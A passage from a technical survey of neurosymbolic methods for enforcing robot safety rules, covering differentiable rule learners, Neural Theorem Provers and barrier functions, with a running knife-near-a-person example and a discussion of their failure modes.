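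In their last group of experiments, Evans and Grefenstette connected ∂ILP to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The combined system had to learn "less than" from pairs of images, and it still found the rule when 70% of the possible digit pairs were missing from training. An ordinary network got steadily worse as more pairs were missing. However, the digit network was already trained and stayed fixed. When Evans and Grefenstette let training also adjust how images map to symbols, the system sometimes changed what the symbols meant. In learning "predecessor", it mapped the image of each digit n to the number 9 − n, so it could use the given "successor" relation unchanged. Its answers were right, but anyone reading the rule with the usual meaning of the digits would have misunderstood it.

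### Learning without templates

Evans and Grefenstette call the need for templates the key weakness of ILP systems, including their own. They tried generating templates automatically, starting with the simplest, but this required a large computer cluster. Later systems search for candidate rules more efficiently. αILP (2023) learns logic programs about visual scenes using beam search, repeatedly extending the most promising rules and dropping the others. NEUMANN, from largely the same researchers, attaches learnable weights to the rules in its memory-saving graph.

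*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, May 2026) starts from a list of atoms that could appear in a rule's body, rather than from candidate rules. For each atom in each rule, the system learns the probabilities of including it, including its negation, and leaving it out. It can therefore learn conditions such as "not sheathed".

ANDRE also replaces the product with a weighted average that gives the lowest scores nearly all the weight. For the five scores in the robot's scene, the published setting gives 0.501, just above their minimum of 0.5. A steep S-shaped curve centred on 0.5 then pushes the result towards 0 or 1. Extra penalties discourage badly formed rules, such as those with a variable in the head that is missing from the body.

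Sharifi and colleagues report that ANDRE found correct rules on all ten classical ILP tasks they tried, as did DFORL, an earlier learner that also needs no templates. Their comparison lists ∂ILP as failing completely on the even-numbers task, a result taken from a 2024 paper. This conflicts with the success rates of 100% and 48.5% that Evans and Grefenstette measured on their two versions of the task.

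ANDRE's larger gains are on artificial data with uncertain inputs, where its average accuracy was about 0.92, compared with 0.76 for DFORL. Sharifi and colleagues report this difference of about 16 percentage points as a 21.63% improvement, which is a relative figure. With deliberately wrong labels, ANDRE's average accuracy on three sets of rules was between 0.71 and 0.75, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 for DFORL. ANDRE recovered 9 of the 14 true rules in those tests. When the researchers put product-based operators back into ANDRE, its accuracy without noise fell from 0.92 to 0.76.

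This seems to contradict the earlier finding that the product generally beats the minimum, but the data were different. ∂ILP learned from exact facts, for which the two operators give the same values and the product has the better gradients. In Sharifi and colleagues' example of their artificial data, a rule is true when each of its conditions scores above 0.5, that is, when the minimum is above 0.5. The test therefore favours an operator that approximates the minimum. If three conditions each score 0.6, the label is "true", but if those scores were independent probabilities, the chance of all three conditions holding would be only 0.22. An engineer whose scores are probabilities shouldn't expect the same gain.

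ANDRE is also not fully independent of templates, because somebody has to choose the candidate atoms. It works on a flat table with one row for each combination of objects and one column for each candidate atom. In the "predecessor" task, there is only one column, which contains the correct answer. If a safety engineer doesn't include a column for `sheathed`, ANDRE can't learn a rule that mentions it.

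The flat table brings back the problem of atoms that support each other. In one task, ANDRE had to learn when two points are connected by an edge in either direction, and one column held the same relation with the points swapped. The rule "X is connected to Y if Y is connected to X" would predict every row correctly by itself, but it derives nothing from the edges alone. ANDRE did find the second rule it needed, which refers to the edges. ∂ILP avoids the problem because it starts the target predicate at zero and has to derive every positive example during training.

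### Reading one program off a mixture

The case for learned rules depends on people being able to read them, but training produces a probability distribution over programs. To print a program, Evans and Grefenstette take every clause with a probability above 0.1, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. When the data has no errors, a successful run puts all the probability on a single program, so printing it loses nothing, but noisy data can leave the probability spread over several programs.

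Suppose ∂ILP assigns a probability of 0.85 to the correct pair of clauses for `holding`, and 0.15 to a pair that combines the gripper rule with `holding(X) :- on(Y,X), holding(Y)`. Under this second clause, the robot also holds whatever lies underneath a held object. Both clauses are above the threshold, so both appear in the printed program. If the robot grips a cup standing on a table next to a knife, the printed program derives that it holds the cup, then the table, then the knife. The safety officer reads this printed program, but the trained mixture is what passed the tests, and it gives `holding(knife)` a score of only about 0.13 after three rounds.

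Conversely, if the probability is spread over more than ten alternatives, all of them may fall below 0.1, leaving the predicate with no rules. An engineer can catch both failures by testing the printed program itself on new scenes and running it in the robot instead of the mixture. The stacking rule then covers stacks of any height again, because an ordinary Datalog program keeps applying its rules until nothing new follows.

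ANDRE's method of extraction is riskier for permissions. It measures the system's uncertainty about each condition as the entropy of the three probabilities, and leaves out any condition whose entropy exceeds a threshold. Suppose the system is learning when the robot may move and, for `person_nearby`, gives 0.70 to the negation, 0.25 to leaving the atom out and 0.05 to including it. The entropy is 0.75, so with the standard threshold of 0.4 the condition is left out, and the printed rule lets the robot move whether or not anyone is nearby. With the threshold of 0.8 for noisy data, the condition stays. Leaving a doubtful condition out of a prohibition only causes false alarms, so an engineer would want different defaults for the two kinds of rule.

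A program with no leftover mixture can still be wrong. Evans and Grefenstette note that if someone flips every label in the task of learning even numbers, ∂ILP learns a definite rule for odd ones. A correct program can also be hard to read. One of their solutions for "less than" lists the numbers upwards from the left-hand digit and checks whether the right-hand digit is among them. The invented predicates have names like `pred1` and `pred2`, so a reviewer has to work out what each one means before judging the rule.

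### Who should set the rules

Ye and colleagues hold that safety rules should come from the institution responsible for the robot. Learning the rules from labelled examples doesn't remove that responsibility. Someone still has to decide whether a sheathed knife near Ann counts as a violation, but the decision is spread across thousands of labels instead of written as one sentence that a committee can debate. Labelled violations are also scarce, because an employer can't let accidents happen just to collect images of them.

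Learning from people who already behave safely would avoid the need for such labels. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) learn constraints from expert demonstrations and write them in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until". They train a robot policy to maximise reward, then use a genetic algorithm instead of gradient descent to search for a constraint that the policy violates but the experts don't. They then train the policy to satisfy that constraint, and repeat the process. In simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, this gave fewer violations than earlier methods, and one learned constraint carried over to a real robot inserting a peg into a shallow hole.

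Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is ill-posed because many constraints fit the same demonstrations. If no expert ever carried a tool near another person, "never carry a tool near a person" fits as well as the rule about sharp tools. It may even score higher, because constraints score higher when they rule out more of the policy's behaviour and have shorter formulas. Repeating the contest with new policies is meant to counter this excessive caution. The algorithm can also reject the correct rule about sharp tools, because a constraint scores zero if even one demonstration violates it. A single expert who once walked past a colleague with a bare knife would be enough to eliminate it.

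The objection from responsibility is much stronger for `violation` than for `holding`. What the robot is holding is a question of fact, so if an engineer's definition leaves out trays, examples can be used to correct it. Whether the robot may carry a sheathed knife past Ann is a decision about acceptable risk, and examples can only record how somebody has already made it. Learned definitions of factual predicates like `holding`, once a person has read and tested them, could therefore fill gaps in a program whose prohibitions people wrote.

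## Proving violations with Neural Theorem Provers

Suppose a new vision system reports `bladed(knife)` where the old one reported `sharp(knife)`. The robot's prohibition mentions only `sharp`, so the violation score drops to zero. Changing the t-norm or computing an exact probability doesn't help, because a logic program treats `sharp` and `bladed` as unrelated symbols. An engineer can add the rule `sharp(O) :- bladed(O)`, but the next vision system may report `serrated` or `pointed`.

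A Neural Theorem Prover (NTP) can apply one rule to several words with similar meanings, because training on known facts places their vectors close together. A rule about sharp objects then also applies to bladed ones, with a somewhat lower score. Rocktäschel and Riedel point out in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* that a single hand-written rule can therefore serve many queries. The NTP also outputs a proof showing the rule and facts it used to detect the violation.

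### Matching symbols by distance

Ordinary backward chaining compares two symbols and gives up if they differ. An NTP instead computes a match score from the distance between their vectors:

match(a, b) = exp(−distance between a and b)

A symbol matches itself with a score of 1. If the vectors for `sharp` and `bladed` are 0.36 apart, their match scores exp(−0.36), or about 0.70. The score is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.05 at a distance of 3, but the score never reaches zero.

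Three modules build the proof by passing along a proof state, which contains the variable bindings and a score that starts at 1. The unify module compares a goal with a fact or the head of a rule, position by position. If one side has a variable, the module records a binding, such as O = knife. If both sides have names, it computes their match score and sets the proof's score to the lower of the match score and the current score. The comparison fails outright only if the atoms have different numbers of arguments.

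The OR module runs unify on the goal and every fact and rule head in the program. For each rule it then calls the AND module, which takes the atoms in the rule's body from left to right, fills in the bindings, and hands each atom back to OR as a new goal. This is the best proof of `violation` when the facts about the tray, the knife and Ann are all certain:

| Goal | Matches | Score of the match | Score so far |
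|---|---|---|---|
| `violation` | head of the prohibition | 1 | 1 |
| `holding(O)` | head of the stacking rule | 1 | 1 |
| `on(O,T)` | `on(knife,tray)` | 1 | 1 |
| `holding(tray)` | head of the gripper rule | 1 | 1 |
| `gripped(tray)` | `gripped(tray)` | 1 | 1 |
| `sharp(knife)` | `bladed(knife)` | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| `near(knife,P)` | `near(knife,ann)` | 1 | 0.70 |
| `person(ann)` | `person(ann)` | 1 | 0.70 |

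A proof's score is the minimum of its match scores, so no proof that relies on matching `sharp` with `bladed` can score above 0.70. The NTP scores every possible proof and returns the maximum. If Bob also stands near the knife, the result is still 0.70, because a second proof with the same score doesn't change the maximum.

The engineer sets a depth limit, d, beforehand, and each time AND passes a goal back to OR, it uses up one level. The proof in the table needs d = 4. Rocktäschel and Riedel used d = 2 in their experiments, which, according to their pseudocode, allows one rule whose conditions all match facts directly.

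### Where the gradient goes

With v = 0.70, the usual penalty −ln(1 − v) is about 1.20. The maximum passes the gradient only to the best proof, and the minimum passes it only to the weakest match in that proof. Rocktäschel and Riedel calculate that, for 1,000 facts and a learned rule with two conditions, only one of a million proofs receives a gradient.

In the robot's scene, the weakest match is between `sharp` and `bladed`. Gradient descent lowers the penalty by moving their vectors apart, so the system unlearns that bladed objects are sharp, and the robot keeps holding the knife.

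The published NTP treats every fact as certain. An engineer who wants to include a network's truth scores could also cap each proof at the lowest score among the facts it uses. With the scores from the running example, and 0.95 for `bladed(knife)`, the lowest score is then 0.5, for `near(knife,ann)`. The gradient moves the knife away from Ann, as it does with the minimum t-norm. But if Ann steps closer and this score rises to 0.9, the match score of 0.70 becomes the lowest. Freezing the vectors would keep the gradient from changing the match score, but the controller would then get no gradient, just as the scene becomes more dangerous.

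Labelling scenes avoids part of this problem. If a person marks the scene as a violation, the loss becomes −ln v, and training moves the vectors for `sharp` and `bladed` closer together. The scores are therefore better for teaching the system what words mean than for teaching the robot how to move.

### Learning rules from templates

An NTP can also learn rules. The engineer supplies a template with unknown predicates, such as

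```
#1(X) :- #2(X,Y), #3(Y).
```

Each unknown predicate starts as a random vector, and training moves it to wherever it helps prove known facts. `#1` and `#3` would have to move close to `holding`, and `#2` close to `on`, to produce the stacking rule. ∂ILP instead keeps a fixed list of candidate clauses and learns their weights.

To print a learned rule, the software replaces each vector with the nearest known predicate and reports the lowest match score between a vector and its replacement as the rule's confidence. This can mislead a reviewer about what the rule covers. Suppose the vector `#2` ends up 0.5 away from `on` and 0.6 away from `inside`. The printed rule mentions only `on`, with a confidence of at most 0.61, but the trained system also applies the rule to a knife inside a box the robot is holding, with a score of up to 0.55. Applying the rule to that case happens to be sensible,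 but the reviewer has approved a narrower rule than the one in use.

During training, the NTP learns to prove each known fact from the others. The fact being proved is hidden, because it would otherwise match itself perfectly and leave nothing to learn. The NTP also trains on false statements, which it generates by randomly replacing objects in known facts and discarding any result that is already known. This treats every unrecorded statement as false, so if nobody has recorded that the scissors are sharp, `sharp(scissors)` may be used as a false example.

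### The 2017 experiments and a correction

Rocktäschel and Riedel tested the NTP on four small knowledge bases, which are collections of facts with gaps to fill. These were Countries (the locations and neighbours of 244 countries), Kinship (family relations in an Aboriginal community in Australia), Nations (political relations among 14 countries) and UMLS (medical concepts). They mainly compared the NTP with ComplEx, a neural network that scores each fact directly from the vectors of its symbols, without rules or proofs.

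The plain NTP learned slowly because its vectors start at random and each example updates only those used in one proof. Rocktäschel and Riedel therefore also trained a version that shared its vectors with ComplEx and learned from both losses. They saved time by processing many proofs at once on a GPU and by keeping only the highest-scoring bindings after matching the first condition of a rule.

The table gives the mean reciprocal rank on three of the knowledge bases. A system scores 1 if it always ranks the true fact above all the false ones, and 0.5 if it always ranks the true fact second.

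| Knowledge base | ComplEx | NTP, as first published | NTP trained with ComplEx | NTP, corrected in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Nations | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| UMLS | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The corrected figures come from *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language* (2019), by Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues, including Rocktäschel and Riedel. They found that an incorrect evaluation function had inflated the original results. Their table has no corrected figures for the version trained with ComplEx, which was the basis for the original claim that NTPs outperformed ComplEx on three of the four knowledge bases. Even in the original figures, this version had a higher mean reciprocal rank than ComplEx only on UMLS, so the claim depends partly on other measures.

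The results on the Countries dataset didn't change. The system found the rules it needed, and its confidence scores reflected how reliable they were. The rule that a place lies in any region containing its surrounding area scored 0.90. The rule that a country lies in the same region as its neighbour has exceptions, and it scored 0.63.

### What the successors repaired

Minervini and colleagues wanted to use NTPs on much larger knowledge bases, where scoring every proof takes too long. Since only the best proof counts, their Greedy NTPs look up only the facts with the nearest vectors for each goal. When the proof is a single match with a fact, this gives the same score and gradient as checking every fact. For rules, the selection is a heuristic that could miss the best proof.

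Greedy NTPs also did better on the small knowledge bases, raising the mean reciprocal rank on Kinship from the corrected 0.35 to 0.76. On part of Freebase, a large collection of general facts, they beat ComplEx only on facts that logical rules can derive (0.977 compared with 0.887) and did slightly worse on the others (0.313 compared with 0.329).

Some correct answers had doubtful proofs. One Greedy NTP correctly inferred that Congo is part of Africa, with a score of 0.787, but its proof used a fact about `AFRICAN_COUNTRY`, whose vector was close to that of `AFRICA`. Minervini and colleagues present this as an interesting explanation, but it also confuses a kind of country with a continent, though the error did not affect the answer in this case.

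*Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* introduced Conditional Theorem Provers, which generate a few rules for each goal instead of going through a fixed list. On the Nations dataset, they needed two rules for each goal, while the original NTP had to try sixty. After training on family trees with chains of two to four relations, they could infer relationships across chains of up to ten, while most other networks lost accuracy quickly. One rule they learned was that a partner's child is one's own child, which is often true but fails for stepchildren.

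In the published algorithm, the generated rules replace the list, so the system might never try the engineer's prohibition. To use the algorithm for safety, an engineer would have to add the fixed safety rules back and make sure the system tries them every time.

In *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, De Jong and Sha (2019) generated artificial data from a rule they had chosen, then checked whether the NTP recovered it. For properties of single objects, it found the rule in 48% of runs when the rule's body had one condition, 4% when it had two and 2% when it had three. Yet with two or three conditions it ranked true facts above false ones about 81% of the time, so testing only its predictions wouldn't have revealed the failure.

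Their explanation is that direct matching competes with rule learning. Suppose Emily has a brother and the system has to prove that she has a sibling. It can apply a learned rule, or it can treat `HasBrother` and `HasSibling` as similar. Whichever proof scores higher at the start receives all the updates and usually stays ahead. In the robot's case, `sharp` and `bladed` might become more similar without the system ever learning the readable rule that connects them.

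De Jong and Sha addressed this by updating several proofs for each example, including the two best of each general form. This raised the success rate for rules with two conditions to 92%. For rules with three conditions, the rate reached 38%, or 64% when they updated the three best proofs of each form. When the data contained two hidden rules instead of one, the rate for rules with two conditions fell to 47%. They did not test rules with four conditions, and the robot's prohibition has four.

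They also warn against reading the score as a probability. A later system, DeepSoftLog, replaces the score with an actual probability. *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic* (2023), which introduced DeepSoftLog, lists three properties that NTPs lack: proofs without redundancy, well-defined scores, and gradients that reach more than a few parameters.

### Recent uses

Matching by similarity has spread further than the NTP itself, especially to systems that reason over sentences. *NLProlog* (2019) uses it to answer questions about text. *NELLIE* (2022) replaces the distance between vectors with a language model's confidence that one sentence follows from another, which can differ depending on the direction of the inference. Every bladed tool may count as sharp, but some sharp objects, such as needles, have no blade. Because distance is the same in both directions, an NTP that applies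 a rule about sharp objects to bladed ones will also apply a rule about blade guards to needles.

Shahid and Rothe's plan checker is the clearest case from 2026 of an NTP in a safety-related role. Other systems from that year keep the vectors but use them differently. *SoftReason* (2026) computes a vector for each predicate from a written description, then applies rules with a t-norm and a soft "or". In principle this could place `bladed` near `sharp` before any fact mentions `bladed`. In *Implementing Tensor Logic*, Shah and Zadrozny (2026) trained matrices that carry out reasoning steps on vectors, and the matrices answered combined queries absent from the training data.

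*High Quality Embeddings for Horn Logic Reasoning* (2026) uses vectors only to guide a backward chainer towards promising rules, which sometimes shortened the search by a factor of ten or more. This use is safer because a bad vector can slow the search but can't create a proof that the rules don't support, as long as the chainer still requires exact matches. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) goes further and keeps the neural and logical parts entirely separate, remarking in passing that NTPs struggle with the precision that formal reasoning requires.

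### False alarms and silence

Predicates with similar vectors don't always indicate similar dangers. Blunt and sharp knives are alike in most respects, and if `blunt` lies only 0.2 from `sharp`, the match scores 0.82. A robot carrying a blunt knife past Ann then gets a higher violation score than one carrying a bladed knife, so any threshold that flags the bladed knife also flags the blunt one. Training pushes the vectors apart only if it includes an example such as the false statement `sharp(butter_knife)` alongside the known fact `blunt(butter_knife)`. Generating false statements by random swaps will mostly produce ones about plates and tables.

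Such a match only causes a false alarm in a rule that prohibits an action, but it is dangerous in a rule that permits one. For example, if a rule lets the robot pass blunt objects to people, the same match gives passing a sharp knife a permission score of 0.82.

Matching constants approximately causes further trouble, because two objects can be similar without being in the same place. If the robot holds a butter knife while a carving knife lies beside Ann, the NTP can use the facts about the carving knife to complete a proof about the butter knife. The survey *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives another example. To prove that Bob is An's child, an NTP may use the fact that An is Bob's mother, by matching "child" with "mother" and each person with the other. An engineer can prevent these mismatches by allowing approximate matches only between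 predicates that describe kinds of objects, and requiring exact matches for individual objects and people.

Matching sentences adds another source of error because Greedy NTPs represent a phrase by the average of its word vectors, which ignores word order. "The first object is above the second" and "the second object is above the first" therefore get the same vector. If the first object is a cup of water and the second is a laptop, only the first sentence describes water above the laptop.

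A missed match is worse than a false alarm because nobody notices it. If `serrated` lies at a distance of 2 from `sharp`, a serrated knife near Ann gets a violation score of 0.14, so the scene looks safe. *Neural Theorem Provers Delineating Search Area Using RNN* (Wu and Li, 2022) describes a system that abandons a proof as soon as a match falls below a set minimum, so the score could disappear altogether. The system also searches only the facts whose predicates a neural network has selected. This saves time, but the search misses any hazard the network doesn't select.

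The search can also miss a violation when every word matches exactly. With d = 2, the NTP can't find the proof for the knife on the tray. Raising d to 4 fixes this, but the NTP still can't find the corresponding proof for a knife on a plate on the tray at any depth, because the original NTP doesn't allow a proof to use the same rule twice. Rocktäschel and Riedel describe this restriction as a simple heuristic to prevent endless loops. Some other proof may still give `violation` a score, for instance by confusing the plate with the tray, but that depends on where the vectors lie. A low score means only that the search found no strong proof, so it is not evidence that the scene is safe.

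Approximate matching also weakens Shahid and Rothe's claim of a provable guarantee. If different symbols have different vectors, a score of exactly 1 means that every match was exact, so the proof is an ordinary logical proof. A score of 0.9 means that at least one step replaced a symbol with a similar one, and the guarantee doesn't cover that replacement.

An engineer can still use the approximate proofs as suggestions. When the NTP proves a violation by matching `sharp` with `bladed`, the software can show a person the proposed rule `sharp(O) :- bladed(O)`. If the person accepts it, the rule joins the written program, where it applies at full strength and only from `bladed` to `sharp`. If the NTP proposes `sharp(O) :- blunt(O)`, the person can reject it before it affects the robot.

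## From a truth score to a barrier function

Every method so far produces a violation score v, and the training loss contains a penalty such as −ln(1 − v). With this kind of penalty, training can still favor breaking the safety rule if doing so lowers the task loss by more than it raises the penalty. Suppose that each rise of 0.01 in v lets the robot work faster, which lowers its task loss by 0.05. The total loss is then lowest at v = 0.8. Giving the penalty a weight of 4.75 moves that minimum to v = 0.05. But if the task later becomes a little more valuable, so that the same rise in v lowers the task loss by 0.06, the minimum moves to v = 0.21, even though the safety rule hasn't changed.

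People who prefer barriers reply that a safety requirement is normally a limit that holds however valuable the task is. If a standard allows at most 5%, then 21% violates it even when the task is worth a lot. With a barrier, the engineer writes the limit into the function and doesn't have to guess how much the task will be worth.

### A limit on the violation score

Semantic loss doesn't set such a limit. It is infinite only at v = 1, and nothing special happens at v = 0.05, where its slope is 1.05, compared with 1 at v = 0. A log barrier moves the infinite value to the limit:

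B(v) = −(1/t) ln(0.05 − v)

The logarithm goes to minus infinity as v approaches 0.05 from below, so B goes to plus infinity. The slope is 1/(t(0.05 − v)), and the positive number t controls how sharply the barrier rises. With t = 10, the robot with the valuable task settles at v = 0.03. When the task becomes more valuable, the score rises only to 0.033. A larger t lets the score come closer to the limit, but the slope then changes so abruptly near the limit that it makes gradient descent difficult. Optimisers therefore start with a small t and raise it in stages.

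The log barrier is undefined beyond the limit, which is awkward because the running example starts at v = 0.342. To use the barrier at all, an engineer would first have to find network weights that keep every training scene below 0.05, and that is already a hard constrained training problem. Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Deep Networks*, got around this by replacing the last part of the curve with a straight line. Let z = v − 0.05, so that z is negative within the limit. Their extended log barrier is

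- −(1/t) ln(−z) if z ≤ −1/t²
- tz − (1/t) ln(1/t²) + 1/t otherwise

The two pieces have the same value and slope where they meet. With t = 10, they meet at v = 0.04, and from there the function rises with a constant slope of 10.

| Violation score | −ln(1 − v) | Slope | Log barrier | Slope | Extended log barrier | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.35 | 3.3 | 0.35 | 3.3 |
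| 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.46 | 10 | 0.46 | 10 |
| 0.049 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.69 | 100 | 0.55 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 | infinite | – | 0.56 | 10 |
| 0.342 | 0.42 | 1.52 | undefined | – | 3.48 | 10 |

The extension gives training a usable gradient at 0.342, but it has a finite value of 0.56 at the limit. It is a steep penalty that becomes a barrier only as t grows without bound. If raising the violation score by 0.01 improved the task objective by 0.12, the task's slope of 12 would exceed the extension's slope of 10, and the score would pass the limit. Raising t to 20 would stop it at 0.046. The engineer therefore still needs a rough estimate of how much the task can gain from a higher violation score, though an overestimate does less harm than with an ordinary penalty, because a large t doesn't push the score far below the limit.

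The steeper slope also affects everything upstream. If the gradient reaches the perception network, the pressure to lower the score of `near(knife,ann)` is 6.8, compared with 1.04 for the ordinary penalty. The barrier therefore gives more reason to worry that the network will learn to overestimate Ann's distance from the knife.

### The comparison with penalties and Lagrangian methods

Kervadec and colleagues' main complaint about penalties concerns those that are exactly zero once a constraint holds, like the DL2 losses. When two such constraints compete, training works only on the one that currently fails, and nothing stops it from breaking the other. The network can then swing back and forth between them. (The penalty −ln(1 − v) doesn't have this defect, as its slope never falls below 1.)

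The textbook alternative is a Lagrangian method, which gives each constraint a weight, called a multiplier, and keeps raising it while the constraint fails. With the extended log barrier, the slope serves as the multiplier, so there is no separate weight to update. Kervadec and colleagues prove that for P constraints on each of N training images, a solution that satisfies them all is within PN/t of the best possible loss, provided it is a global minimum of a convex problem. Neural network training isn't convex, so the bound doesn't apply. It would be loose anyway, since one constraint on each of 1,000 images with t = 10 gives a bound of 100.

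Their experiments tested image segmentation, in which a network marks the pixels that belong to an object. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is 1 when the marked region exactly matches the true one. In an artificial test, the network had to pick out the darker of two circles without any labelled pixels, using only limits on the region's size and the position of its centre. A standard Lagrangian method scored 0.005, a modified one 0.798 and the extended log barrier 0.945. On prostate scans with three competing constraints, the penalty and both Lagrangian methods scored 0.000, while the barrier scored 0.813, compared with 0.880 for a network trained on fully labelled scans. The multipliers in the modified Lagrangian method can only rise, and after 200 passes through the data, those for one constraint averaged 350 million.

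With a single size constraint and a few labelled dots, the gap was much smaller, with the barrier scoring 0.823 and the better Lagrangian method 0.790. This suggests that barriers help most when many constraints compete, as they would in a workplace with a long list of safety rules. But the validation scans came from only ten patients, and the published spreads cover the last ten passes of training, so they don't show how much results vary between runs. The comparison also includes only methods available in 2019.

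In *L3Ms*, Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024) use the same function to enforce minimum values for rewards, such as one based on response length, while fine-tuning a language model on a task. Their relaxed log barrier is Kervadec and colleagues' function with 1/t renamed μ. In their experiments, a Lagrangian method also satisfied the constraints, but the barrier reached a lower task loss. These constraints are not logic rules, but the formula would also allow a violation score in place of a reward.

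An engineer who did so would have to decide what the limit applies to. Dhillon and colleagues constrain the average over all prompts and responses, noting that constraining every response is stronger but difficult in practice. For the robot, an average limit of 0.05 permits five certain violations in every hundred scenes if the other ninety-five score zero. Kervadec and colleagues put a separate barrier on each training image, which suits a safety rule better. However, this limits only the scores on those images, and the robot will also work in scenes outside the training set.

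### Keeping a physical state safe

A control barrier function (CBF) limits the robot's movements instead of the network's outputs. It starts from equations of motion, usually of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. Here x is the state (positions, speeds and so on), ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the command to the motors. The engineer chooses a smooth function h that is non-negative in the safe states. Then h is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, some available command satisfies

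ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. According to *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026), most people choose α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant.

Suppose Ann is standing still, the knife is d metres from her, and the robot directly controls the speed u at which the distance grows. With h = d − 0.5 and γ = 2 per second, the condition is u ≥ −2(d − 0.5). The knife may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away and at up to 0.2 metres per second when it is 60 centimetres away, but at 50 centimetres it may not approach at all. If the robot's task software commands an approach at 0.8 metres per second from 60 centimetres away, a safety filter replaces this with the nearest permitted speed, 0.2 metres per second. In general, the filter finds the nearest permitted command by solving a quadratic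 program, a small optimisation problem that standard software solves very quickly.

Control theorists call a set forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) explains why the condition has this effect. At the boundary h is zero, so the condition requires ḣ ≥ 0 there, and Nagumo's theorem then implies that the system can't cross. An older version of the condition required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, so the knife could never move any closer to Ann, even from the far end of the room. The term −α(h) removes this unnecessary restriction by allowing h to decrease while it is positive.

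If the knife ends up 40 centimetres from Ann, h is −0.1, and under the condition the knife must move away at 0.2 metres per second or more. This brings the distance back towards 50 centimetres.

Moving people are a harder case. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024), a survey of methods with formal guarantees, treats freely moving people as a source of non-determinism, so a guarantee has to hold whatever they do. If Ann can walk towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second and the robot can back away at only 1, no command satisfies the condition at the boundary, so d − 0.5 is not a control barrier function. The robot would need another way to be safe, such as letting go of the knife or covering the blade.

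### "And", "or" and the side on which smoothing errs

Logic enters when a safe set has several parts. To stay away from both Ann and Bob, the robot has to keep the smaller of the two distances above 50 centimetres, so "and" becomes the minimum of the separate h functions. If satisfying one condition out of several is enough, "or" becomes the maximum. "Not" reverses the sign. Minimum and maximum have sharp corners where the smallest or largest function changes, and there the filter's command can jump from one moment to the next, which motors can't follow accurately. Molnar and Ames therefore smooth them. Their smooth maximum is the log-sum-exp formula that the violation score used for "or", with κ in place of 1/γ. Their smooth minimum is the same formula with the signs of the inputs and the result reversed:

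smooth minimum = −(1/κ) ln(Σ exp(−κhᵢ))

The smooth minimum of N functions is never above the true minimum and at most ln N/κ below it, so a larger κ gives a closer fit. If the smooth minimum is non-negative, so is every hᵢ. However, the filter can be stricter than necessary. Suppose the knife is 55 centimetres from both Ann and Bob, and κ is 10 per metre. Both functions are 0.05, but their smooth minimum is −0.019, so the filter moves the knife away although it is already far enough from both. With ten people at equal distances, the robot would have to keep the knife at least 73 centimetres from each.

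The smooth maximum overshoots by the same amount, which is dangerous because it can count an unsafe position as safe. Suppose the knife must stay out of a rectangular zone around Ann's workbench. The knife is outside if it is to the left of the zone, to the right, in front or behind, and each of these four conditions has its own function. Near a corner, two of the functions are about equal, and with κ = 10 the smooth maximum is still zero when the knife is 7 centimetres inside both edges. Molnar and Ames correct this by subtracting a buffer. A buffer of ln 4/κ is always sufficient for four functions, but it keeps the knife 14 centimetres away from the sides of the zone. In their example with a rectangular obstacle, they use ln 2/κ because only two functions meet at each corner, and the smoothed boundary then passes very close to the true corners.

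*Control Barrier Functions for Abstraction-Free Control Synthesis under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Niu and Clark, 2020) uses a different smooth maximum, an average that gives larger values exponentially larger weights. An average can't exceed the largest value, so it needs no buffer. But improving an alternative that is far below the others gives it more weight and can pull the average down, so the gradient may point the wrong way.

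The same overshoot only causes false alarms in the violation score, because "or" joins ways of breaking the rule. In a barrier, "or" joins ways of being safe, so if an engineer copies the formula over without the buffer, the overshoot can make an unsafe state count as safe.

A correct formula also doesn't ensure that the robot can obey it. Suppose Ann and Bob approach the robot from opposite ends of a corridor. The robot can satisfy the constraint for either person by moving away from them, but once both are close enough, no single command satisfies both constraints. Molnar and Ames prove that their combined function is a control barrier function if the separate constraints never conflict in this way. That proof doesn't cover the corridor, where merging the constraints into one function still leaves the robot without a command that satisfies both.

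### Rules about time

Many safety rules mention time, for instance "put the knife in the drawer within 10 seconds, and stay away from Ann until then". Signal temporal logic can express these rules using "always", "eventually" and "until" with time limits. *Barrier Function-based Collaborative Control of Multiple Robots under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2021) translates such formulas into barriers that change over time.

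For "eventually", the barrier starts with a loose requirement and tightens it. For example, the knife might at first have to be within 3 metres of the drawer, with that limit shrinking steadily to 1.55 metres after 5 seconds and 10 centimetres at the deadline. A robot that satisfies the barrier at every moment therefore gets the knife close enough on time. For "always", the barrier must be at least as strict as the original condition throughout the period. "Until" combines the two using a smooth minimum. Lindemann and Dimarogonas tested the method on a group of three wheeled robots.

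Their part of the logic has no "or", so it can't express the rule that the robot must either keep its distance or let go. *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) addresses the full language. Akella, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures*, also allow "or", starting from a demonstration. An expert shows one movement that satisfies the formula, and a robustness score measures its margin. If the score is 0.3 metres and changes by at most 1 metre per metre of deviation, every path within 0.3 metres of the demonstrated one also satisfies the formula. The barrier keeps the robot within that distance. Their proof assumes that the commands can push the state in every direction. This assumption fails if the state includes Ann's position, because the robot can't move Ann.

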